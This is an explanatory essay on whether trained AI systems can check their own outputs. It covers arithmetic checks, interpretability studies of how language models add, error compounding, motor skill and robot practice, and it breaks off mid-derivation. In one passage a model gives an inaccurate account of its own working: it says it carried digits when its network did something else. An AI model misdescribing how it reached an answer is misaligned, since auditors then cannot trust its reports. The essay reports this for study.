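# Can learned AI systems perform explicit analytical checking of their own outputs?

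## What are a trained skill, a procedure and a check?

People learn both basketball free throws and multiplication on paper by practice. A player cannot decide to be certain of the next throw, but someone who has multiplied two numbers can become surer of the answer by going through the working again or testing it by another route. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now get most of their abilities by training, much as the player does, and their results are good on average but not guaranteed in any single case. Whether such a system can still check its own output, explicitly and step by step, is a question for psychology and the theory of computation as well as for engineering.

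The conditions for a basketball free throw are about as favourable as any in sport, because the distance is constant and nobody defends. Even the best players still miss, and *Muscle synergy during free throw shooting in basketball* describes the deciding factors as unknown. Players in the National Basketball Association made 78% of their free throws in the 2022–23 regular season, and the figure in college basketball is below 70%, according to *Basketball free-throw training with augmented reality-based optimal shot trajectory for novice shooters*. Some of the scatter comes from motor noise, small unintended variations in movement that the elbow and wrist partly make up for late in the throw. A player who makes 78% of free throws will make ten in a row about 8% of the time, if the throws are independent.

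Extra effort has a more definite benefit with the sum. Suppose a clerk gets one multiplication in twenty wrong and does each one twice, separately. If the two attempts are independent, both will be wrong about once in 400 times, and even then the clerk will notice unless both gave the same number. This ability to lower the chance of error on a chosen occasion by putting in more effort is *reliability on demand*. Independence is a large assumption, though, because a clerk who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will get the same wrong answer every time.

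A *skill* is an ability that a person gains through practice or training and uses without following explicit steps. A *procedure* is a sequence of explicit steps, each of which a person can inspect and repeat. A procedure can depend on skills. Long multiplication is a procedure, but each of its steps calls for a fact like 7 × 8 = 56, which most adults recall from memory, and recall is a skill. Recall can fail, but the procedure is still reliable because its steps are small and written down, so anyone who doubts one can redo it.

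A *learned system* is one whose behaviour comes from parameters (adjustable numbers) set by training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most language models are learned systems of a kind called the transformer, a neural network that passes its input through a stack of layers. One run from input to output, with no written intermediate steps, is a *forward pass*. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a circuit of constant depth, in which a longer question adds more to process in parallel but no more layers. Depth grows only when the model writes something and reads it back. Each pass produces one token (a word or piece of a word), which is added to the input for the next pass, so an answer that follows a thousand tokens of working comes after a thousand passes. The text that a model writes for itself before its final answer is its *reasoning trace*, or chain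 of thought.

Some newer transformers, discussed in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), run the same block of layers repeatedly, which complicates the idea of a fixed number of layers. By He and colleagues' argument, this changes little in principle as long as the number of repeats is constant, because the depth still does not grow with the question.

### The parts of a check

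A *check* tests a particular output against a stated criterion and either accepts or rejects that output. Casting out nines, a way of testing arithmetic that Indian mathematicians described around 950, is a simple and complete example.

We can check the claim that 347 × 28 = 9,716 by adding up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. The digits of 347 add up to 14 and then to 5, and those of 28 add up to 10 and then to 1. Multiplying these results gives 5 × 1 = 5. The digits of 9,716 add up to 23 and then also to 5, so the answer passes. An answer of 9,726 would fail, because its digits add up to 24 and then to 6.

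The method works because 10, 100 and 1,000 are each one more than a multiple of nine, so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by nine. Since (9n + a)(9m + b) equals ab plus a multiple of nine, the product of two numbers leaves the same remainder as the product of their remainders, so a correct answer always passes the check.

This example has five parts that any check has in some form: a claim (347 × 28 = 9,716), a criterion the claim must meet (the remainders must agree), a test procedure that produces the evidence (adding digits), a comparison (5 against 5) and a decision (to accept). MyEducator's *1.5 Audit Defined* reproduces the American Accounting Association's definition of auditing, which has a very similar list: assertions, established criteria, evidence, the degree of correspondence between assertions and criteria, and a report to interested users.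 IUPAC, the international union of chemists, adds in its own definition that auditors must not be responsible for the thing they are auditing, though it still allows internal audits, which an organisation conducts on itself. Self-checking in AI may not meet that condition, because the *solver*, the system that produces the answer, and the *verifier*, whatever judges it, may be the same network.

Suppose the clerk writes 9,761, which has the digits of the right answer in a different order. The digits still add up to 23 and then 5, so the answer passes the check even though it is wrong by 45. The clerk made no mistake in the check, and anyone who repeats it will get the same result. Matching remainders are necessary for a right product but not sufficient, so the check is incomplete even though it is completely explicit.

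A different check, based on division by 11, catches this error. It alternately adds and subtracts the digits of each number, starting from the right. This gives 6 for 347 and 6 for 28, and their product, 36, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11.

| Answer offered for 347 × 28 | Nines (5 needed) | Elevens (3 needed) | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,716 | 5, passes | 3, passes | Yes |
| 9,726 | 6, fails | 2, fails | No |
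| 9,761 | 5, passes | 4, fails | No |

### Two error rates

A verifier's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Its *false rejection rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects. The terms come from biometric security, where a system checks whether people are who they claim to be. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the *false reject rate* as the proportion of truthful identity claims that a system incorrectly denies.

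Casting out nines has a false rejection rate of zero, as long as the checker adds the digits correctly. Its false acceptance rate is about one in nine if the errors are spread evenly across the possible remainders. Suppose a clerk does 900 sums and gets 810 right. The test passes all 810, along with about 10 of the 90 wrong ones, so an answer that passes is right about 98.8% of the time, up from 90%. If the clerk also casts out elevens, only about one wrong answer in 99 passes both tests, and an answer that passes both is right about 99.9% of the time.

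That calculation depends on the errors falling evenly, and a particular clerk's errors may not. If the clerk tends to swap two digits when copying the answer, casting out nines will miss every one of those mistakes. A false acceptance rate therefore depends on both the verifier and the solver's characteristic errors, and a rate measured on one solver may be badly off for another.

Casting out nines gives a yes or no, but many verifiers produce a score, so somebody has to choose a threshold for accepting an answer. A stricter threshold accepts fewer wrong answers but also rejects more right ones. NIST suggests that a good compromise for unlocking a phone might be to let a stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and shut the owner out once in 100,000. Either rate means little without the other, because a verifier that accepts everything never rejects a right answer.

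### Where a self-check can sit

The phrase "the language model checked its answer" can mean that the checking happened inside one forward pass, in a second passage written by the same model, or in an outside program that the model called.

If a network tests its answer at all within a forward pass, it does so through numbers passed between layers, which a reader cannot go over line by line like written working. The number of steps it can work through in one pass is also limited. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports experiments on planning problems where a model can do better than chance only by working through several steps internally. Models discovered deeper plans than earlier work had suggested, but still fell well short of models trained on a curriculum, which had managed at least 15 steps in a single pass even when the networks were small. At least part of the shortfall therefore comes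 from what ordinary training finds rather than from what the layers could hold.

A single pass can do more when it has a written trace to judge. He and colleagues find that this requires each step in the trace to follow, by a short computation, from the question and a bounded number of earlier steps. The verifier can then test all the steps in parallel and accept if every one holds. If the trace skips over a long stretch of work, a one-pass verifier would have to redo that work, and it lacks the depth to do so. They argue that if the trace contains only a conclusion, any one-pass verifier for it would also be a one-pass solver. That seems right when there are few enough possible answers to try them all at once. It is less convincing for a problem like factoring a large number, where multiplying two proposed factors is easy but finding them is hard. The formal theory of checkers depends on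 such gaps between checking an answer and finding one.

A second written pass can have any number of steps, and readers can inspect them. A model can cast out nines in text just as a clerk can on paper. But every line still comes from the parameters that produced the original answer, and if those parameters encode an error like 7 × 8 = 54, the review may repeat it.

An outside program, such as a calculator, removes that worry. A *checker program* is a verifier that is fixed and hand-written rather than learned, and it runs the test the same way each time. But the model usually still decides what to submit to it. If the model sends 374 × 28 to the calculator instead of 347 × 28, the calculator will multiply correctly, but the result won't answer the original question.

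### Automatic and deliberate thought

Psychologists have long distinguished automatic from deliberate thinking, a distinction that resembles the one between skill and procedure but may not match it. In the popular version, a slow, logical System 2 corrects the mistakes of a fast, intuitive System 1. *Emotion Beyond Bias* summarises one of the more careful, less sweeping versions, in which Type 1 processes run autonomously without using working memory, the limited store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about, while Type 2 processes depend on it and support hypothetical thinking.

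The longer lists of contrasts have not held up well. *Dual Process Theory* collects many of them, such as unconscious against conscious, rapid against slow, and holistic against analytic. It points out that just six such pairs allow 64 combinations, so it would be surprising if the features always fell into the same two groups. Automatic thinking is also not the same as faulty thinking, since some intuitions are logical. Critics go further and hold that intuitive and deliberate judgement follow the same rules. In their support, *Old Wine in a New Bottle* cites a brain-imaging study in which the same brain networks were active whether people judged emotional faces intuitively or deliberately. This is fairly weak evidence, because one network could well carry out two different procedures.

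The dispute most relevant to self-checking is about how the two kinds of thought interact. In what *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* calls the default-interventionist model, automatic processes keep proposing answers, and deliberate thought acts as a verifier, stepping in when needed to evaluate and perhaps override them. In the parallel-competitive model, both run at once and compete for control of behaviour, which makes deliberate thought look more like a second solver.

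Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus applied a view of human skill to neural networks in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). In their account, a chess beginner follows rules about material and control of the centre. A more experienced player sees things like a weakness on the king's side, and the right move simply occurs to a master. They saw no reason to think that the master uses the beginner's rules or any others. A master can go back to the rules, but then plays haltingly and clumsily. Neural networks seemed to them to fit this picture because the modeller supplies examples and the network adjusts itself, without any theory of the subject.

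They did not conclude that such networks deserved trust. Even tens of thousands of examples do not determine all of a network's parameters, so two networks can agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones. They retold a story, which they called a legend, about an army network trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to recognise shadows. They proposed starting a network with concepts and rules, as a human student starts, and then letting experience reshape it.

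Not everyone accepts that the rules disappear. According to *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry*, automatic processing does follow rules, which practice has made implicit. If a trained skill contains no steps, a check can only test its output, but if the steps are merely hidden, somebody might recover and audit them. Researchers can at least look for them in an artificial network by examining its internals.

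In 2017 the writer Sarah Constantin guessed that neural networks were generally doing effortless thinking, because they excelled at recognising patterns and learning movements, which people do effortlessly. Constantin was describing the systems of the time and did not claim that machines could never do more. Constantin also distinguished effort from explicitness. Climbing a mountain, for example, takes constant effortful attention but not much systematic thought. Language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, which reopens the question of whether learned systems can do only effortless thinking.

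## How does a trained network compute an answer?

Addition is a good place to look for whether a trained skill contains hidden steps, because the school procedure is familiar. To add 36 and 59 on paper, a child adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. A language model that answers "95" without showing any working must use either an equivalent procedure or a different one, within a single forward pass. Several groups of researchers have looked inside networks to find out which.

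### Tracing 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The model's individual neurons (units) are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate much of the model's processing with 30 million *features*, which are units that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They then graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They also recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see what it did in arithmetic.

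The graph for 36 + 59 had two main paths, which ran in parallel. One estimated the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a "lookup table" feature, in effect the memorised fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

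The rough estimate supplies the tens digit, so no step in this process corresponds to carrying the one. The estimate doesn't need to be very accurate, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart and any estimate between 90 and 100 is closest to 95. An estimate of 92 works even though it is three too low. If the paths combine this simply, a bad estimate would make the answer wrong by ten, while an error in the last digit would usually make it wrong by less.

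The same 6 + 9 lookup feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as when the model continued a table of astronomical observation times or predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, which ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Interventions like this are better evidence than the graph because they change the original model rather than the imitation of it.

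The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the sum again within that conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had described a correct way to add, but not the one the network had used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this happens because the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but has to develop its own way of doing arithmetic in a single pass.

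Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, conclude more generally from this mismatch that a person's ability to explain a method is fair evidence that they use it, but a language model may use separate mechanisms to explain a method and to compute an answer. An auditor who asks a model for its working after the fact may therefore get a method the model didn't use. That working could still be useful, since column addition is a second way to reach the answer, but only if the model carries out the addition instead of writing steps to fit a number it has already given.

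A single traced sum is limited evidence of how a network computes its answers. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. The imitation network also leaves part of the original network's computation unexplained.

### Waves, circles and rules of thumb

Other groups have found a similar division between size and remainder using different tools and models. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) further trained GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, on sums of numbers up to 260. It then got 99.74% of unseen sums right. Each layer of the model adds to a score for every possible answer, and the researchers used Fourier analysis to break these scores into waves along the number line. A wave that repeats every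 two numbers can peak at all the even ones, so it helps determine whether the answer is odd or even, but not how large it is. A wave that repeats every 520 numbers has a single broad peak, which gives the size only roughly. For 15 + 93, the sum of the five strongest waves peaks at 108.

The researchers also tracked the model's best guess from layer to layer. Between layers 20 and 30 it was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right number, and later layers corrected it. They then trained a network with the same design from scratch on addition alone, and it used only the long waves and was less accurate. When they started it with a pretrained model's number representations, it reached perfect accuracy on the test sums.

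In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe how a network might produce such waves. Suppose the network represents a number *a* as a point on a circle, at an angle of 360° × *a*/*T*, where *T* is the circle's period. Adding the angles for *a* and *b* then gives the angle for *a* + *b*, just as moving a clock hand 6 hours on from 8 brings it to 2. They call this the "Clock" method. They found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, along with a straight line that represents the number's size, and a circle stretched along a line forms a helix.

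The researchers traced the stages of this process in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, copied the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 turned them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turned that into an answer. To test this, the researchers ran the model on one sum, inserted the fitted helix for a number from another sum, and measured how far the answer moved towards the other sum's answer. Inserting the helix moved it nearly as far as copying over the model's whole internal state for that number.

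A circle with a period of 100 is in theory enough to distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise would turn 17 into 18. On a circle with a period of 10 they are 36° apart, and with a period of 2 they are on opposite sides. The network combines these circles, using the long periods to place the answer in the right region and the short periods to distinguish it from nearby numbers.

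The most detailed account of how a trained network computes an answer is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. It examines how Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle of twelve, where moving six places from August would lead directly to February.

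A group of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons, does most of this adding, and the model uses the same group for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers switched these neurons off, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead lowered it only to 86%. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through 6 + 8 as a set of small sums done in parallel. The remainders are 0 on division by 2, 4 on division by 5 and 4 on division by 10, and larger circles separate 14 from 4 and 24. Goodfire calls the evidence incomplete because the researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to steer the model's answers.

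In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a much less orderly process. They identified the neurons that mattered most for arithmetic, and about 200 in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the correct answers. They could match 91% of these neurons to simple rules of thumb. One neuron, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made numbers in that range slightly more likely as answers. For 226 − 68, many such small effects add up to favour 158. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

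| Study | Models | Rough size comes from | Finer detail comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for approximate numbers | Lookup of last digits |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mainly GPT-2-XL, with extra training | Long waves | Short waves, with periods around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | A line and a circle of 100 | Circles of 2, 5 and 10 |
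| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Circles of 20, 50 and 100 | Circles of 2, 5 and 10 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Neurons for ranges of numbers | Neurons for other number patterns |

Casting out nines also relies on remainders, but these networks use them to compute the answer, not to check a finished one. How networks check a sum that is already written is a separate question.

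### Does this count as an algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark call their finding an algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues deny that there is one. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. Much of it seems to come from whether neurons are described singly or in groups. A neuron that is active only for odd sums looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but alongside a neuron for even sums it looks like part of a circle with a period of 2. Feucht and colleagues found such a pair, and when they switched both neurons off, the model's answers blurred towards neighbouring numbers. They could also sort all 28 neurons into clusters by period, and the neurons in each cluster together indicated the correct angle.

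Queloz and Beckmann argue that a system with unreliable parts is not necessarily unreliable. For 36 + 59, "near 92" and "ends in 5" are each inadequate answers, but together they give exactly 95. This seems correct, though it only shows that a collection of rough rules *can* be reliable. Whether a particular collection is reliable has to be judged by its results. On the same 10,000 sums, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured accuracies of 98.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B. The Clock method is mathematically exact, but a network can carry it out inexactly, with slightly wrong angles.

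The network uses a general method that works on sums not in its training data, and in that sense the method is an algorithm. It is still not a procedure, because its steps are not explicit. Researchers needed special tools to recover even part of it, and the model's own description did not help them.

A network can contain the right method and still give a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B often fails on questions like "what month is twenty months after October?" Feucht and colleagues took the model's internal state from month questions it had got wrong and inserted it into ordinary addition prompts. In 63% of these trials, the model then gave the correct sum (30 in this example). In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back into a month. Queloz and Beckmann describe a similar case in which models failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable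 ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

### A network that does carry

Training can also produce something much closer to the school procedure. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained very small transformers to do only addition. To meet their standard, they had to understand the network's method, identify and test every kind of awkward case, and measure an accuracy of at least 99.9999%, or at most one error in a million sums.

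The difficult cases in addition are long chains of carries. In 55555 + 44445, the carry from the last column passes through every other column and produces 100000. Only a few in every 100,000 random five-digit sums have a chain this long, so a network can be right nearly all the time without learning to handle such sums. An earlier single-layer network was about 99% accurate but failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222.

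The problem is harder for a transformer than for a child, because the transformer writes its answer from left to right. It has to settle the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit. The researchers found that their two-layer network does so by sorting each pair of digits into one of three classes:

- If the digits add up to 10 or more, the column definitely produces a carry.
- If they add up to 9, it produces a carry only if it receives one from the right.
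- If they add up to 8 or less, it can't produce a carry.

In 44444 + 55556, the last column is a definite carry and the other four are conditional, so the carry passes through every column and the first digit of the answer is 1. The network combines these classes across the columns to work out each digit. The researchers confirmed the role of each component by disabling it and seeing which sums went wrong. They trained seven such networks, for numbers of five, six and ten digits, and all used the same method and met the accuracy standard.

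This is good evidence that gradually adjusting parameters can produce an exact procedure. But the researchers already had a theory of addition, so they knew which cases were rare and could add extra examples of them to the training data. People training a general language model rarely have that help. The accuracy figure is also a measurement on samples, not a proof. A network that got 10,000 of the ten billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers wrong would still meet the standard.

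### What written steps add

All of these computations happen in one forward pass, where the fixed depth sets a limit. Queloz and Beckmann point to the work of William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who proved results about what idealised transformers can compute. In one pass, such a transformer can solve only problems that are within reach of a circuit of fixed depth, in which each gate does little more than count its inputs. That covers more than one might expect, including adding or multiplying two long numbers. It probably doesn't cover problems in which each step depends on the last, such as following a ball under five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles. ("Probably" is needed because nobody has proved that fixed-depth circuits can't do this.)

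Writing intermediate steps raises the limit, though a handful of extra tokens makes little difference. If the number of written tokens can grow in proportion to the length of the question, the transformer can follow the cups by writing down the ball's position after each shuffle. If it can grow as some fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube, the transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of the length. These theorems guarantee that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

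In practice, models that don't write out their steps fall far short of the theoretical limit. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99, then asked them to add up the numbers for a list of words. This needs no planning or outside knowledge, and in theory a network could do it largely in parallel. Yet even very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add the numbers for more than six words when they had to answer immediately.

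Results on the same test were very different when models wrote out their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of that model, handled more than 100 words with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These were leading models in September 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them, so the gap between answering at once and writing out the steps is more informative than the exact counts.

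### How errors build up

Each written step carries a small risk of error. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets *t* steps in a row right with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. A model that is 99.9% likely to get each step right has about a 37% chance of getting 1,000 steps in a row right. To raise that chance to 99%, it would need to be about 99.999% likely to get each step right.

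Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half. This number is ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point can therefore make the tasks a model can finish ten times longer, so they think single-step tests understate progress.

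The formula assumes a constant error rate, but in the experiments the rate often changed. When the models were given one word per turn and wrote out no reasoning, nearly all of them got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. That corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per step, well below its accuracy on the first step.

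To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that it contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled a long record better, but mistakes in it still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be partly because their reasoning traces didn't refer back to those answers.

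Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) found weaker performance in a more recent test, reported in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. They gave 15 open-weight models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, a list of numbered instructions such as "add the first result to the second", and let them write at length before answering. On average, the models got 63% of five-step procedures right, but only 20% of those with 95 steps. Accuracy fell by about a further 24 percentage points when a step could use results from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest ones. Arithmetic errors were not the only problem, since some models skipped steps or never gave an answer. The models also almost never corrected a wrong first answer.

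These averages don't fit a single error rate per step. A score of 63% on five steps would imply about 91% accuracy per step, and at that rate almost no 95-step procedure would come out right. The averages combine very different models. Two did badly at every length, while several others started well and lost more than 55 points. Some of the decline may also come from harder arithmetic, since repeated multiplication and division can produce awkward numbers and the researchers required answers to match to three decimal places.

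The formula also assumes that nobody catches a mistake along the way, and even a weak check can change the result a lot. Suppose a model takes 1,000 steps, each with 99.9% accuracy, and checks each one with a method no better than casting out nines, which misses about one error in nine. If it correctly redoes every step that fails the check, its chance of a perfect run rises from 37% to about 89%. Voting among several attempts at each step can also stop errors from building up, but both methods work only to the extent that the check or the other attempts don't repeat the original mistake.

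## Can a perceptual or motor skill be made reliable on demand?

A model that adds up a list in writing can check each line as it goes, but a golf swing or a glance at a road sign leaves no written steps to check, so it is less obvious how to make one more reliable. More training often lowers the average error rate. Reliability on demand, however, requires that more effort on a particular occasion lower the chance of error on that occasion.

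### Trying harder at a practised movement

The obvious way to put more effort into a movement is to slow down. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts found a simple relation between the time people take to reach a target, its distance *D* and its width *W*:

time = *a* + *b* log<sub>2</sub>(2*D*/*W*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants for a particular person and task. Halving the width of the target adds the same amount of time, *b*, whatever the original width. People can therefore become more accurate by taking more time, which is a form of reliability on demand.

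However, most of the evidence for this trade-off comes from people with little practice at the task, and the trade-off can reverse for experts. Researchers asked golfers to putt either with as much time as they needed or as fast as they could, within three seconds. Novices were more accurate with the extra time, while experienced golfers were more accurate when they hurried.

One likely reason is that extra time lets experts pay attention to their own movements. Beilock, Carr and colleagues, in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), asked 21 experienced golfers to putt a ball onto a mark less than two metres away. During practice, the ball stopped an average of 15.1 cm from the mark. When the golfers also had to listen for a particular tone, the average was 13.7 cm, which was not significantly different. When they had to monitor their swing and say "stop" as the club came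 to rest, the average rose to 19.4 cm.

In a second experiment, right-footed football players dribbled a ball through a slalom course. Experienced players did better with the right foot when they were distracted, but better with the weaker left foot when they paid attention to it. Novices did better with either foot when they paid attention. The effect seems to depend on how practised the movement is, not just on how good the player is.

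According to the researchers, practice joins many small steps into a single unit that runs without working memory. Attention to the skill splits the unit up again, which slows it down and creates a chance of error at every join. By contrast, splitting long multiplication into steps lets someone check it.

Pressure may impair skills in the same way. When Sian Beilock offered golfers money for good putts and brought in an audience, experts became about 20% less accurate on putts of three to five feet, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Science of Choking Under Pressure*. Scientific American describes an earlier experiment in which Beilock and Carr trained 54 novices in three groups. One group practised normally, one practised while distracted, and one practised in front of a video camera, believing that a golf professional would criticise their performance. Only practising on camera stopped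 the novices from getting worse under pressure, presumably because it got them used to watching themselves.

Pressure also harms mental arithmetic, but apparently for a different reason. People under pressure did worse on difficult problems they had practised little, which place heavy demands on working memory, but no worse on problems they had practised many times. Worry seems to take up the working memory that the calculation needs. People can get around this in arithmetic by writing down intermediate results, but a golf swing has no equivalent.

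### Choosing the action and carrying it out

These experiments tested one kind of effort, attention to the mechanics of a movement. A golfer can also spend longer judging the distance and the slope of the green, and nothing in the results suggests that this would do harm.

*Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) divides a skill into selecting the right action, which draws on knowledge of facts, and "motor acuity", the precision that comes with practice. Stanley and Krakauer argue against Hubert Dreyfus, who compared rules to training wheels that a cyclist eventually takes off.

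Much of Stanley and Krakauer's argument concerns H.M., a patient who could not form lasting memories of events after brain surgery for epilepsy. Over three days, H.M. got better at tracing a star while looking at it in a mirror, although he didn't remember the task from one day to the next. Many scientists concluded that a person can acquire a skill without retaining any facts about it. Stanley and Krakauer point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every day. In a later experiment, other patients with amnesia improved with unfamiliar tools, but only when someone explained each day what the tools did and how to use them. On this reading, the patients kept acuity but not skill, because a skilled person doesn't need to be told each time what the tools are for.

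This is convincing about what it takes to begin an action, but it is weaker evidence about what an expert does during one, since an expert could need facts to start and then act from habit. Stanley and Krakauer reply that players also use knowledge during play, for example when they switch from a groundstroke to a drop shot because of where the opponent is standing. Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, agrees with them. Krakauer, in the lecture slides *Intelligence*, concedes slightly more to Dreyfus by saying that practice can turn deliberation into "intelligent reflexes", stored responses that are fast but still serve a goal.

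If this division is right, people can make motor skills somewhat more reliable on demand, mostly through selection. Suppose a tennis player gets 60% of hard serves in and 90% of cautious ones. On an important point, the player can choose the cautious serve and cut the chance of a fault from 40% to 10%. Trying harder at the cautious serve probably won't cut it to 1%, because the remaining faults come from limited acuity, which only practice improves.

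### Robots that practise

A *robot policy* is the learned function that turns a robot's camera images and instructions into movements. It is usually trained to imitate people who steer the robot by remote control. Several groups have added *reinforcement learning*, in which the robot tries the task itself and training adjusts the policy towards actions that earn a higher reward.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms on 12 tasks, such as pushing a memory card into its slot, fitting a timing belt over pulleys and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. In their system, HIL-SERL, a network first learns to recognise success from camera images, and its output is used as the reward. A person then demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. After that the robot practises, and for most tasks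 the person takes over briefly when the robot goes wrong, less often as it improves. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of practice, and the timing belt took six.

Each of the 12 policies then succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Policies trained by imitation, in most cases with as many demonstrations and corrections, succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and only 2% with the timing belt.

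*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar success on eight tasks, including pouring and folding towels and cardboard boxes. The better imitation policies had an average success rate of 67.8%. Reinforcement learning on batches of recorded attempts raised that to 91.8%, and a short period of live practice raised it to 100%. The final policies completed 1,000 trials without a failure, including 250 towel-folding trials by a single policy.

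Larger, more general policies fail more often. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Physical Intelligence that makes espresso, assembles boxes and folds laundry. Practice roughly halved its failures on the hardest tasks, and its final success rate was above 90% on every task except folding a varied pile of laundry. To test whether practice could also remove one particular mistake, the researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy folded it correctly 97% of the time.

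Two papers from 2026 follow the same pattern. In *Achieve What You Imagined*, reinforcement learning raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%, with individual tasks ranging from 48.9% to 100%. *ReF-HIL* keeps the combination of demonstrations and human corrections, and uses HIL-SERL as one of its baselines on five new tasks. The percentages can't be used to rank these systems because the tasks are so different.

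All of this answers the first question. Practice can make a robot's average error rate very low, at least on a narrow task.

The answer to the second question is more mixed. Luo and colleagues think their policies are reliable because practice builds a "funnel" of familiar positions around the successful path, from which the robot has learned to get back on course. Their robots could insert a memory card while someone moved the motherboard, and could pick up a part again after someone forced the gripper open. The policy therefore corrects itself during a single attempt, but training fixes how it does so, and an operator can't tell it to be more careful with an especially valuable motherboard.

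The operator can still allow a second attempt, as Luo and colleagues did when their robot assembled a whole IKEA shelf. This helps most if the two attempts fail independently. It also depends on the first failure doing no damage and being detected, and whether a robot can detect its own failures is a separate problem.

### What a perfect record can establish

A score of 100 out of 100 does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If a robot fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, we can set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

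*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

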